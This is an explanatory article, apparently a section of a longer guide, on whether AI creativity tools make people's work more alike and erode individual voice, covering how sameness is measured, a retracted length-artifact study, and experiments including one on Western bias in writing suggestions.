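# Ethical guidelines for AI creativity tools: homogenised work and the loss of individual style

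## What are AI creativity tools, and what could they erase?

A creativity support tool is software meant to help a person come up with, make or revise creative work. The idea is older than generative AI. *Designing Interactions with Generative AI for Art and Creativity* (Hu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who describes such tools as extending people's ability to make discoveries or inventions. Researchers define the category differently. *Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025), a review of 173 evaluations of such tools, included even pen and paper but excluded any system that generates content the user never edits.

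AI creativity tools are built on generative AI. Hu and colleagues adopt a definition of a generative system as one that "uses existing media to generate new, plausible media". Existing media here means the work of a very large number of writers, artists and musicians, and its use has raised three fears. One is that everybody's work will come to look alike. Another is that people who write with a machine will stop sounding like themselves. Some artists also fear that anyone will be able to order work in their style. People often treat these as a single problem, using a phrase like "the death of originality", but they would harm different people, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

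AI creativity tools differ in how much of the making they do for the user. Feedback tools do the least. *Artly* (Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that comments on an illustration the artist has already drawn. The artist steers the comments by choosing tags that describe the style they want. Idea generators suggest what to make and leave the making to the user. Many people use ChatGPT this way, and *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compares it with a much older idea generator, the Oblique Strategies deck, whose cards carry instructions such as "Turn it upside down".

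Writing assistants work on the text itself. *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?* (2025) gives the examples of Wordcraft, which fills gaps in a story and elaborates on or rewrites passages, and Dramatron, which helps write scripts for stage and screen. One-shot generators do the most, turning a short description into a finished piece. Rajabli and colleagues name Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Leonardo.Ai for pictures, and Suno does something similar for songs. Newer image tools, such as the GPT-Image-2.6 models that OpenAI's *Changelog* lists for November 2026, both generate and edit images.

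Cox and colleagues' rule excludes a Midjourney picture from the category if the user keeps it unedited. That is sensible in a review of how people interact with tools, but it makes less sense for the harms discussed here, since an unedited picture adds to the stock of published images just as an edited one does.

### How the models produce words and pictures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this a few thousand times to produce a short story.

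Most image generators work by diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts the estimated noise over many steps, while the user's description steers each step towards pictures with similar captions. Some newer systems instead predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text, and music generators use both methods on sound. Both kinds of model store a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted, rather than a folder of pictures to cut and paste from. There is therefore no file marked with an artist's name that a company could delete, though a model can still sometimes reproduce a training picture closely.

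Developers make a language model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for general readers. In pre-training, they run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights until it predicts text well. The result is a base model, which is awkward to use because it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce five more, because many web pages continue that way.

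Instruction tuning makes the model usable by training it further on example requests and answers. Training on worked examples like these is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning usually follows. In the common form that Anthropic describes, people rank two or more texts, and further training pushes the model towards outputs like the higher-ranked ones. A second model, trained to predict the rankings, often does most of the scoring. Some developers publish the same model at several of these stages, so researchers can compare the versions to study at which stage variety is lost.

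Sampling temperature is a setting that developers can apply after all this training, at the moment of the draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula. If the model assigns probability $p(x)$ to token $x$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws from

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Higher values make them more equal, and lower values concentrate them on the likeliest tokens, until at zero the model always picks the most probable one. In NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a Google model completes a sentence about the sky on a sunny day. At 0.1 the only likely answer is "blue", while at 2.0 it may be "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse". In an invented example, a model at a temperature of 1 gives "blue" 80 per cent, "clear" 15 and "chartreuse" 5. The shares become roughly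 59, 26 and 15 at a temperature of 2, and 96, 3 and less than 1 at 0.5.

The evidence on whether raising the temperature fixes sameness is less encouraging than Anthropic's statement to its users that higher settings lead to "more creative and diverse outputs".

- *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports no systematic effect of temperature on style in either of the two languages it covers, though its authors accept that the setting can change what a text is about.
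- *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes a test on a pool of openly published models at settings from 0.2 to 1.0. Only the version that had stopped at supervised fine-tuning responded much: a score for how alike its stories were fell from 99.2 to 76.9.
- In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), higher temperatures did push stories further apart in meaning. Yet the comparison model at 1.2 still came nowhere near the variety that a model trained for diversity reached at 0.8.

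So raising the temperature adds some variety, but not much within the range these experiments covered. The formula suggests one reason. If a model gives one word a probability of 99.9 per cent, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the probability of the only alternative from 0.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

Several leading models no longer support changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always does. Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Users of these models can vary the output mostly by changing how they word the request. OpenAI warns that Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and supplies a paragraph of instructions for suppressing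 stock phrases.

### Three harms and who bears them

Homogenisation means that works by different people become more alike than they would have been without the tool. The loss falls on the public, who have less variety to choose from in what they read, watch and hear. Every story in a magazine may be good, and better than its author could have managed alone, while the magazine as a whole has become dull. The loss isn't visible in any single work because it is a drop in group-level diversity, meaning how much the works of many people differ from one another. Detecting it requires comparing many works at once, usually with a numerical measure of similarity.

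A user can also lose their voice, the recurring habits of wording, rhythm and punctuation that mark a text as one person's. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bhat and colleagues, which found that suggested phrases can change the form and content of what people write even when the writers dislike the suggestions. They also cite a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that help from a language model tends to widen a writer's vocabulary but may weaken the feeling that the text is their own. A richer vocabulary is an improvement by many standards, but it may not be the writer's own.

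Style imitation is the generation of new work in the recognisable manner of a particular artist or author, who may never have used the tool. It follows from the way the models learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless example: a model trained on enough 19th-century English romantic poetry can write new poems in a similar style. A model can imitate a living illustrator in the same way, but the illustrator still needs to earn a living. The style need not have been in the original training data, because light additional tuning now allows fine-grained style transfer, as *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) notes.

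These harms can occur separately, as an invented example shows. Ten writers each want ideas for a story set in a lighthouse. Working alone, each thinks of four, and no two writers think of the same one, so the group has forty different ideas. Now suppose they all consult the same chatbot, which repeatedly offers the same eight plots, such as the keeper's ghost or the ship that never arrives. Each writer takes five of these and adds one of their own. Every writer now has six ideas instead of four, but the group has at most eighteen different ideas instead of forty, and any two writers share at least two.

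Part of the difficulty with homogenised work is that the individual writer has no reason to complain. Anderson and colleagues found that each person covered more categories of ideas with ChatGPT than with the card deck, but that ideas were more alike across the group. They point out that users can see all their own ideas but cannot easily compare them with other people's. A user can correct for repetition in their own list, but not across ten people's lists when they have seen only their own.

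Writers can also lose their individual voices without their work becoming less varied, and the reverse is possible too. Suppose a rewriting tool randomly assigned each user one of a hundred sharply different prose styles. The texts might become more varied as a group, but hardly any users would sound like themselves. If the ten lighthouse writers instead took their plots from the chatbot but wrote every sentence unaided, their voices would survive but their plots would still overlap.

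Imitating an artist's style can make work more varied overall while harming that artist. Suppose a hundred novelists use an image generator for their book covers, and all the covers come out glossy and softly lit. Ten of the novelists then ask for the style of one illustrator, who works in heavy black line, and the tool imitates her well. The covers are now more varied, which benefits people browsing in a bookshop, but the illustrator's work has ten new competitors that she neither drew nor earned anything from. A less capable tool, whose imitations drifted back towards the gloss, would have added less variety and done her less harm. If ninety novelists asked for her style, the covers would be nearly uniform again, and she would be even worse off.

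A company therefore cannot show that its tool is harmless by reporting that the outputs are diverse. It also cannot treat every technique as simply good or bad. Fitting a model to samples of a user's own earlier work protects the user's voice, but fitting it to an illustrator's portfolio without her permission is style imitation.

### Two meanings of erasure

The word "erasure" has two nearly contradictory meanings in this subject. In ordinary speech, it means the loss of a style, which harms people and their work. This happens when an assistant removes a writer's odd punctuation and long sentences from a draft, or when imitations become so common that people can no longer recognise an artist's work by its style.

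"Concept erasure" is an engineering technique that removes a concept, such as an artist's style, from what a trained model can generate. Engineers need a technique for this because what a model learns is spread through its weights, with no separate file to delete. Concept erasure changes the model, not the artist's pictures, and is used here to protect the artist by making her style harder to imitate. An illustrator who demands that a company erase her style from its model is trying to keep that style from being lost. Her request may slightly inconvenience novelists who wanted heavy black line, who will have to hire her, learn to draw it themselves, or go back to glossy images.

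## How is sameness between works measured?

A thousand short stories make 499,500 pairs, too many to compare by eye, so researchers use software. A model called an encoder first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. MiniLM, a small and popular encoder, represents each text with 384 numbers. Other encoders make embeddings of pictures.

An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Once the software has scaled every arrow to a length of 1, the cosine is simple to compute. Multiply the first number in one embedding by the first number in the other, do the same for the remaining positions, and add up the results. The usual notation for this sum is $x_i \cdot x_j$.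 For a group of $n$ works, the most common measure of sameness is the average over all pairs:

$$H = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cdot x_j$$

In an invented example, three lighthouse stories have embeddings of only two numbers each. A story about the keeper's ghost is (1, 0), one about a ship that never arrives is (0, 1), and one about a ghost ship is (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0 between the first and second stories, 0.8 between the first and third, and 0.6 between the second and third. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the sum is 2.8 and $H$ is 2.8/6, or about 0.47. If the second story's author switches to the keeper's ghost, so that its embedding is also (1, 0), $H$ rises to about 0.87.

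The encoder determines which kind of similarity $H$ measures, and often that isn't plot. *FicSim* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders on 90 works of fan fiction, each over 10,000 words long, using the writers' own tags to judge which stories were alike. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, one leading encoder's similarity rankings scored 41 for whether two stories had the same author, 13 for plot and 7 for theme. A tool that replaced every writer's voice with its own could therefore raise $H$ even if the plots stayed as varied as before.

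Two measures can also disagree about the same works. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared computer programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The programs' wording became more alike, but embeddings meant to capture each program's approach to the problem gave no evidence of convergence. Anyone who claims that work is becoming more alike therefore needs to say in what respect.

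### Counting ideas instead of averaging

Averaging over pairs is a popular but not very good way to measure diversity. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 measures could rank collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in the right order of diversity. They varied one of three things at a time: how many topics a collection covered (variety), how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics (balance), and how different the topics were from one another (disparity). Mean pairwise distance, which rises as the average cosine falls, did worse than several alternatives on all three, and the paper advises against using it. Its performance also changed with the encoder. The test covered single sentences rather than whole stories.

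In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out that average dissimilarity becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If a large collection is evenly divided among completely unrelated ideas, the average dissimilarity is about 0.5 with two ideas, 0.75 with four, 0.88 with eight and 0.94 with sixteen. Going from eight ideas to sixteen raises the score by only about 0.06.

The effective number of ideas avoids this. Someone first sorts the works by idea, and the formula then uses each idea's share $p_k$ of the works:

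$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

The sum inside the brackets, including its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Ecologists use the same formula to count species. Van Dam (2019) explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* that the result is the number of types a perfectly balanced collection would need to be equally diverse.

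If ten stories are split evenly between two ideas, the entropy is 0.693 and the effective number of ideas is 2.0. If eight stories use one idea and the other two each use a different one, the effective number is about 1.9. The scores are nearly the same, even though one idea dominates the second group. The effective number should therefore always be reported with the share of stories that use the most common idea, which is 50 per cent in the first group and 80 per cent in the second.

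Sorting works into ideas requires judgement. The Vendi score avoids this step by starting from the similarity between each pair of works. The calculation puts these similarities in a table, divides every entry by the number of works, $n$, and applies the entropy formula to the table's eigenvalues, which describe how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The score runs from 1, when all the works are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. The three lighthouse stories score about 1.9 before the writer of the missing-ship story changes plots.

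### Alike compared with what?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot twice for a metaphor about time, and it answers first that time is a river and then that time is a thief. The ideas are different, but their embeddings will be close together because both answers are short English sentences about time in a literary tone.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the cosine similarity between pairs of answers. Pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers to unrelated prompts typically scored about 0.11. A similarity of 0.8 between answers to one prompt is therefore far above the typical score for unrelated prompts, but only modestly above the typical score for different ideas on the same prompt.

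A null comparison is the similarity expected if the claimed effect were absent. A value of 0.11 is a weak comparison because any writer who sticks to the subject will exceed it. A value of 0.7 is stricter, and Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity between the models' answers.

The size of an effect can depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, compared 51,240 stories that five language models had written from the same 10,248 prompts, using 213 narrative features such as who tells the story and how the conflict ends. Stories that different models wrote from the same prompt were 41 per cent closer to each other than stories written from different but similar prompts. When Sedaghat Payam kept only the 690 prompts that had a very close match elsewhere in the collection,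 the figure fell to 25 per cent. These 690 prompts may be unusual in other ways, which could explain part of the fall, but the result suggests that much of the original figure came from the prompts.

The right baseline for measuring homogenisation is the work that a tool's users would have produced without it, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitute is work by a similar group of people without AI, but such groups are getting harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three prompts, but suspected that a language model had written most of the answers and so didn't use them as a baseline.

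### An effect that was mostly text length

In August 2026, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago posted a paper reporting that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressive users did not. In November, Liu replaced it with *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026), which retracts the finding and repeats each of the original analyses with a better measure. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) examines what went wrong and how many other studies might have the same problem.

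The original study used 6.06 million comments posted between 2019 and 2025 on two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. It calculated $H$ for each group in each month using DeBERTa, an encoder not trained to compare sentences. Even two randomly chosen comments have DeBERTa embeddings with a cosine similarity of about 0.92. DeBERTa produces a list of numbers for each token, and the study averaged these lists to get one embedding per comment. The lists have a large part in common, and averaging over more tokens cancels out more of what is particular to a comment while leaving that common part. Long comments therefore look alike whatever they are about.

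Liu and Shu tested how length affects $H$ by shortening 20,000 long comments. $H$ was 0.904 when they kept only the first 10 words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150. The writers and subjects were the same throughout, yet the difference was eight times the effect that Liu had originally reported for conservatives. Using an encoder trained for sentence similarity did not reliably remove the length effect. With BGE, $H$ rose from 0.452 to 0.612, while with mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

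Conservative users' comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. $H$ fell and levelled off with them. The original analysis extended the early downward trend past December 2022, found that the real figures were above it, and attributed the gap to ChatGPT.

Liu and Shu tested how much of the result length could explain by replacing every comment in their sample with a randomly chosen comment of similar length, from any group and any month. This length-only placebo reproduced 81 per cent of the reported difference between conservatives and progressives. Cutting one fixed pool of comments to the lengths observed in each month reproduced 78 per cent.

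They corrected this by sorting comments into five bands by length, calculating $H$ within each band, and averaging the five results. The difference between the two camps was then statistically indistinguishable from zero under all three encoders. Several statistical methods had supported the original finding, but all of them used the same faulty monthly figures, so their agreement was weak evidence for it.

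Liu and Shu found the same problem on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, but there the lengths moved in the opposite direction. They analysed 575,000 answers from eight sites. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity under DeBERTa jumped after November 2022, as we would expect if ChatGPT were making answers more alike. But answers had also grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux, and the length-only placebo jumped by more than the real figures.

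*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) presents evidence that changes of meaning within a text, more than its length, make embeddings crowd together. This may be right, since cutting a comment after ten words also removes any later change of subject. The distinction makes little practical difference when comparing two forums, because longer comments usually contain more such changes. Su and colleagues tested their software package, *emb-diversity* (2026), only on passages of 201 to 300 characters to stop long texts from distorting the results.

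### Which studies are at risk

Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies that measure homogenisation or diversity with embeddings. They rated ten as having at least a medium risk of the length problem: six of the 12 that compare different periods, and four of the 19 that compare groups at a single time. None of the time-series studies they could check had adjusted the similarity measure for length. The ratings are Liu and Shu's judgement, and a high rating means that someone should check the result against the original data, not that the result is wrong.

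Randomised experiments are safer, particularly when the groups write texts of similar length. If people are assigned the AI at random, the groups should not differ beforehand in what they write about or how much they write. The AI can still make people write more, so text lengths need checking afterwards.

The best-known experiment of this type held up fairly well when re-tested. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, measured the cosine similarity between each story and the average of the others in its group. Liu and Shu re-tested the 293 stories with three encoders. Under all three, including DeBERTa, stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were more alike than those by unaided writers. The AI-assisted stories were also 10 to 17 per cent longer. After controlling for length, the effect under DeBERTa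 fell to 0.21 standard deviations and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A common correction distorted the result far more than the length difference did. Because embeddings have so much in common, researchers often subtract the average embedding from each one, which is called centring, and then rescale the results to a length of 1. When Liu and Shu did this to the stories, the effect reversed under all three encoders, and AI appeared to make the stories more varied.

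Subtracting the average embedding before computing cosine similarity can make near-copies look like opposites. If two stories' embeddings have a cosine of 0.98 and the average lies exactly halfway between them, subtracting it leaves two very short vectors pointing in opposite directions. Cosine ignores length, so their similarity becomes −1. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average than the others, so this method exaggerated their small differences most. Measuring each story's squared distance from the centre of its group, which takes length into account, recovered the original effect.

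Studies that compare periods can reduce the risk by comparing only texts of similar length and by reporting the length-only placebo beside the main result. These steps don't control for changes in subject matter. Liu and Shu studied 30 political events and found that comments from separate discussions became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, then returned to normal by the sixth week. People were discussing the same news, which doesn't mean their styles had converged. A study of songs from before and after AI music generators arrived would similarly have to account for changes in musical fashion.

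## Does using AI make different people's work more alike?

On average, using AI makes different people's work slightly more alike. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which some people use an AI tool and others work without it, and researchers compare how alike the work is within each group. The effect varies with the task and with how much of the work people give to the AI. The evidence is more consistent for ideas than for writing style.

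### Two experiments from 2024

Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether using AI makes people's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser recruited 293 people online and asked each to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups: one worked alone, one could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for a single story idea, and one could ask for up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and the writers still had to produce the story. Of the 100 writers offered one idea, 82 took it, and of the 98 offered up to five, 93 took at least one.

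Another 600 people each rated six of the stories without knowing that some of the writers had access to AI. They scored each story for novelty and for usefulness. Usefulness meant roughly whether the story suited its readers and could be developed into a publishable book.

| Change compared with writers who had no AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
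| Similarity to the rest of the group (scale of 0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma because each writer gains while readers get less variety. Their writers had no financial incentive to be original. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) examines such incentives.

The gains went mainly to the less creative writers. Before starting, all the writers took a quick creativity test, listing ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised the stories' novelty by 10.7 per cent and their usefulness by 11.5 per cent, bringing them level with the high scorers' stories. Raters liked the high scorers' stories about equally with or without AI. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ detectably between the groups.

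The similarity scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100, so a rise of 0.87 looks tiny. Doshi and Hauser compare it with the range of the unassisted stories' scores, which was only 8.1 points. The rise was 10.7 per cent of that range, and the rise for writers offered five ideas was 8.9 per cent of it. These percentages do not mean that the stories became about 10 per cent more alike. Some of the rise may reflect the greater length of the AI-assisted stories, as Liu and Shu's re-test suggested.

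The assisted stories were most likely more alike because their writers drew on GPT-4's ideas. Stories by writers offered one idea were on average 5.2 per cent more similar to an AI idea than unassisted stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. If the ideas also resemble one another, the stories based on them will too.

Another possible explanation is that AI narrows each person's thinking. People who have seen an example often find it hard to think past it, which psychologists call fixation. Anderson and colleagues could test this because they collected many ideas from each person instead of one story. Their 36 participants produced 1,271 ideas, though the analysis excluded three people who hadn't followed instructions. Everyone used both ChatGPT and the Oblique Strategies cards, with eight minutes for each task. One task was to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with,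 and another was to say what would happen if a fog hid everything but people's feet.

When people used ChatGPT, their ideas were closer to the centre of the group's ideas (an average distance of 0.24) than when they used the cards (0.28). The variety within each person's own list did not differ detectably. This suggests that ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas, rather than causing individuals to fixate on particular ideas. That is unsurprising, since 31 of the 36 participants pasted the task's wording straight into ChatGPT, though only one copied an entire answer without editing or selecting from it. People who tried more unusual requests did not produce detectably more distinctive ideas.

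Anderson and colleagues suspect that the cards did better because users have to interpret them, while ChatGPT's suggestions can be used as they are. Someone who draws "Destroy the most important thing" has to work out what that could mean for a stuffed toy, and different people will reach different answers.

The study was small, and the difference between the groups' ideas only just reached statistical significance. It also had no condition in which people worked without a tool, so ChatGPT may have narrowed the group's ideas, or the cards may have widened them.

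### The average across 19 studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It combines 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers searched academic databases for work published between 2022 and early 2026 and kept only studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. Many of these studies measured similarity with embeddings, while others asked human experts to judge how varied the work was.

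The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a pooled effect of $d = 0.334$. Here $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would score as more typical than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The result held when the researchers varied their analysis, and publication bias (journals' preference for positive findings) did not explain it.

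The effect is probably small partly because people don't simply hand in what the AI gives them. The difference in diversity is much larger when the AI writes the whole text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Moon, Green and Kushlev, which found that human essays contributed roughly two to eight times more to collective diversity than GPT-4's essays. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most experiments have instead studied AI as an assistant to a person who remains in charge. The average effect could therefore understate how alike work becomes when people delegate most of it to AI.

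The effect also varies by type of task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found it was strongest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. One plausible reason is that a defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so people lean more on the AI's obvious ones. The analysis found no strong evidence that the effect differed among open-ended exercises, writing and visual art.

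The evidence is less clear on whether the effect lasts after people stop using the tool. A few of the studies gave people a new creative task after they had worked with AI, and the similarity seemed to carry over. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Zhou and colleagues that found homogenisation persisted after people lost access to AI. But Dolan notes that the meta-analysis had few studies on this point, and few on real-world work.

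Most of the 19 studies concern text, and hardly any cover music tools. Songwriters who use AI may well face the same problem as novelists, but the meta-analysis provides little evidence either way.

### When the suggestions come from another culture

An average measure of similarity does not show whose writing changed to become more like whose. If a tool pulls everyone towards one way of writing, people who already write that way lose little. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) examined this with 60 Indian and 58 American writers, who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A little over half of them were shown suggestions from GPT-4o for completing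 their sentences as they typed. The suggestions were meant to be at most ten words long, and writers pressed the tab key to accept them.

The suggestions had a clear Western bias. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first when Indian writers wrote about food, and Christmas first when they wrote about festivals. None of the 24 Indian writers working alone named sushi as a favourite food, but it appeared in three essays written with AI. Indian public figures made up 54 per cent of choices without AI and 44 per cent with it. These are small numbers, and people often ignored the first suggestion.

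The average cosine similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Writing within each country also became more alike. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions and cannot show which group moved, so Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted pieces from one country with unassisted pieces from the other. AI moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing ($d = 0.22$) more than it moved American writing toward unassisted Indian writing ($d = 0.12$).

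They also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country. It was right for 90.6 per cent of pieces written without AI and 83.5 per cent of those written with it. On the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored about 55 per cent. An email asking for leave contains few references to national food or festivals, so AI probably changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

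The essays on biryani illustrate the kind of detail that can be lost. One participant writing without AI described cooking the dish in the Malabar style with nutmeg and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. An essay written with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices" and the way it melts in the mouth. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how common the pattern was.

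The direction of the effect is plausible, but the significance tests overstate how certain the results are. They treat every pair of essays as a separate observation, although the 2,784 cross-country pairs without AI came from only 53 people. Indian writers also took about 53 per cent of their text from the tool's suggestions, compared with 42 per cent for Americans, so some of their larger shift may reflect how much AI text they accepted, and not only its Western bias.

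### Writing outside the laboratory

A typical experiment lasts less than an hour, so people have little time to tire of the tool or learn to work around it. Studies of real writing can cover years, but researchers usually cannot tell who used AI.

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. The words became more varied, while the ideas became less varied both within essays and between them. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, and the more varied wording accounted for the higher ratings. Differences in length and subject matter, which undermined the Reddit study, could also distort this comparison between periods. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI again produced more varied words and more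 similar ideas.

If wording and ideas can move in opposite directions, a study of style alone may find little homogenisation. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Vivan Doshi (not the Anil Doshi of the story experiment) and Li studied the style of 2,100 people who posted on the chat platform Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release. Their data run from January 2021 to December 2024.

The researchers scored how AI-like a text was by comparing how well two language models predicted it. One was a version of GPT-2 that they trained only on text from before 2022, and the other was Llama 3, a more recent model from Meta. A text scored high if Llama predicted it well and GPT-2 predicted it badly. The researchers then used clustering software to group the writers by how this score and six other features, such as sentence length and punctuation, had changed.

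- Some 370 authors, or 18 per cent, had moved towards AI style.
- Another 442, or 21 per cent, had moved away from it.
- The largest group, 866 authors or 41 per cent, kept a broadly stable style while writing more about AI.
- The remaining 20 per cent did not fit any group.

By mid-2023 the average score had risen by 23 per cent on Discord and by 15 per cent in a separate collection of computer-science papers, but most of the rise had reversed by the end of 2024. Doshi and Li suggest that writers began to avoid phrases that made them sound like a chatbot. That may be right, but the data contain no direct evidence of writers' motives.

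These groups are weaker evidence of AI's influence than they appear, because some people's writing would drift in each direction over several years even without ChatGPT. The groups were more distinct than those in a randomised comparison, with a separation score of 0.43 against 0.31, but that does not show that AI caused them. The AI-likeness score may also reflect new slang and other changes in ordinary English, since Llama was trained on more recent text. People chatting on Discord are also not necessarily doing creative work or using AI to write their messages.

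Still, the study gives reason to doubt that everyone's style is steadily becoming more like the chatbot's. It does not contradict the experiments, most of which measured similarity of meaning. People could keep their own ways of writing, or even exaggerate them, while getting more of their ideas from the same source.

### What a small effect means when very many people share a tool

The researchers who conducted the meta-analysis told Dolan that effects too subtle to notice in one instance may matter at the scale on which people now use AI. The scale matters because the same influence acts on many people, though adding participants to a study does not in itself increase $d$.

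Writers have always taken suggestions from friends, teachers and editors, but different writers ask different people, so the suggestions mostly change their work in different ways. If they all ask the same chatbot, its suggestions tend to change their work in similar ways, and adding more writers doesn't cancel this out.

A small change can also be invisible to each writer but obvious to someone who sees a lot of work. Suppose, for example, that AI raises the chance that two stories share a plot from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. A writing class of ten has 45 pairs of stories, so the expected number of matching pairs would rise from 0.45 to 0.54, which nobody would notice. For an editor with 1,000 submissions, the same proportional change would mean that the average story shares its plot with about 12 others instead of 10.

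How much variety the public loses also depends on how many people use the tool. Experiments usually compare a group in which everyone can use AI with a group in which nobody can, while real populations are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the mixed case. Let diversity be the average dissimilarity between two randomly chosen works, and let $x$ be the share of people who use AI. Then

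$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_0 + x^2 D_1 + 2x(1-x) D_{01}$$

Here $D_0$ is the diversity of unassisted work, $D_1$ is the diversity of AI-assisted work, and $D_{01}$ is the average dissimilarity between an unassisted work and an assisted one. The three terms cover pairs in which neither work was made with AI, both were, or only one was.

Suppose $D_0$ is 1, $D_1$ is 0.8 and $D_{01}$ is 0.95. Diversity is then about 0.99 when 10 per cent of people use AI, 0.93 when half of them do and 0.8 when everyone does. The first tenth of people to adopt AI lowers diversity by about 0.01 and the last tenth by about 0.03, because more people are already using it when the last tenth adopts it. Diversity could therefore change little at first and then fall faster as the remaining people adopt AI.

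Under the formula, AI use can also make the whole collection more varied when only a few people have adopted it. This happens if AI-assisted work differs more from unassisted work than unassisted works differ from one another, so that $D_{01}$ is larger than $D_0$. Early users of a tool with an unfamiliar style might have this effect until too many others adopted it.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how the diversity of work changes as more people use AI. They collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from people who used AI in different ways, then mixed these with unassisted work in different proportions. In a further experiment on hypotheses, they offered each of three groups of 50 people a different kind of help from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which participants could accept or decline.

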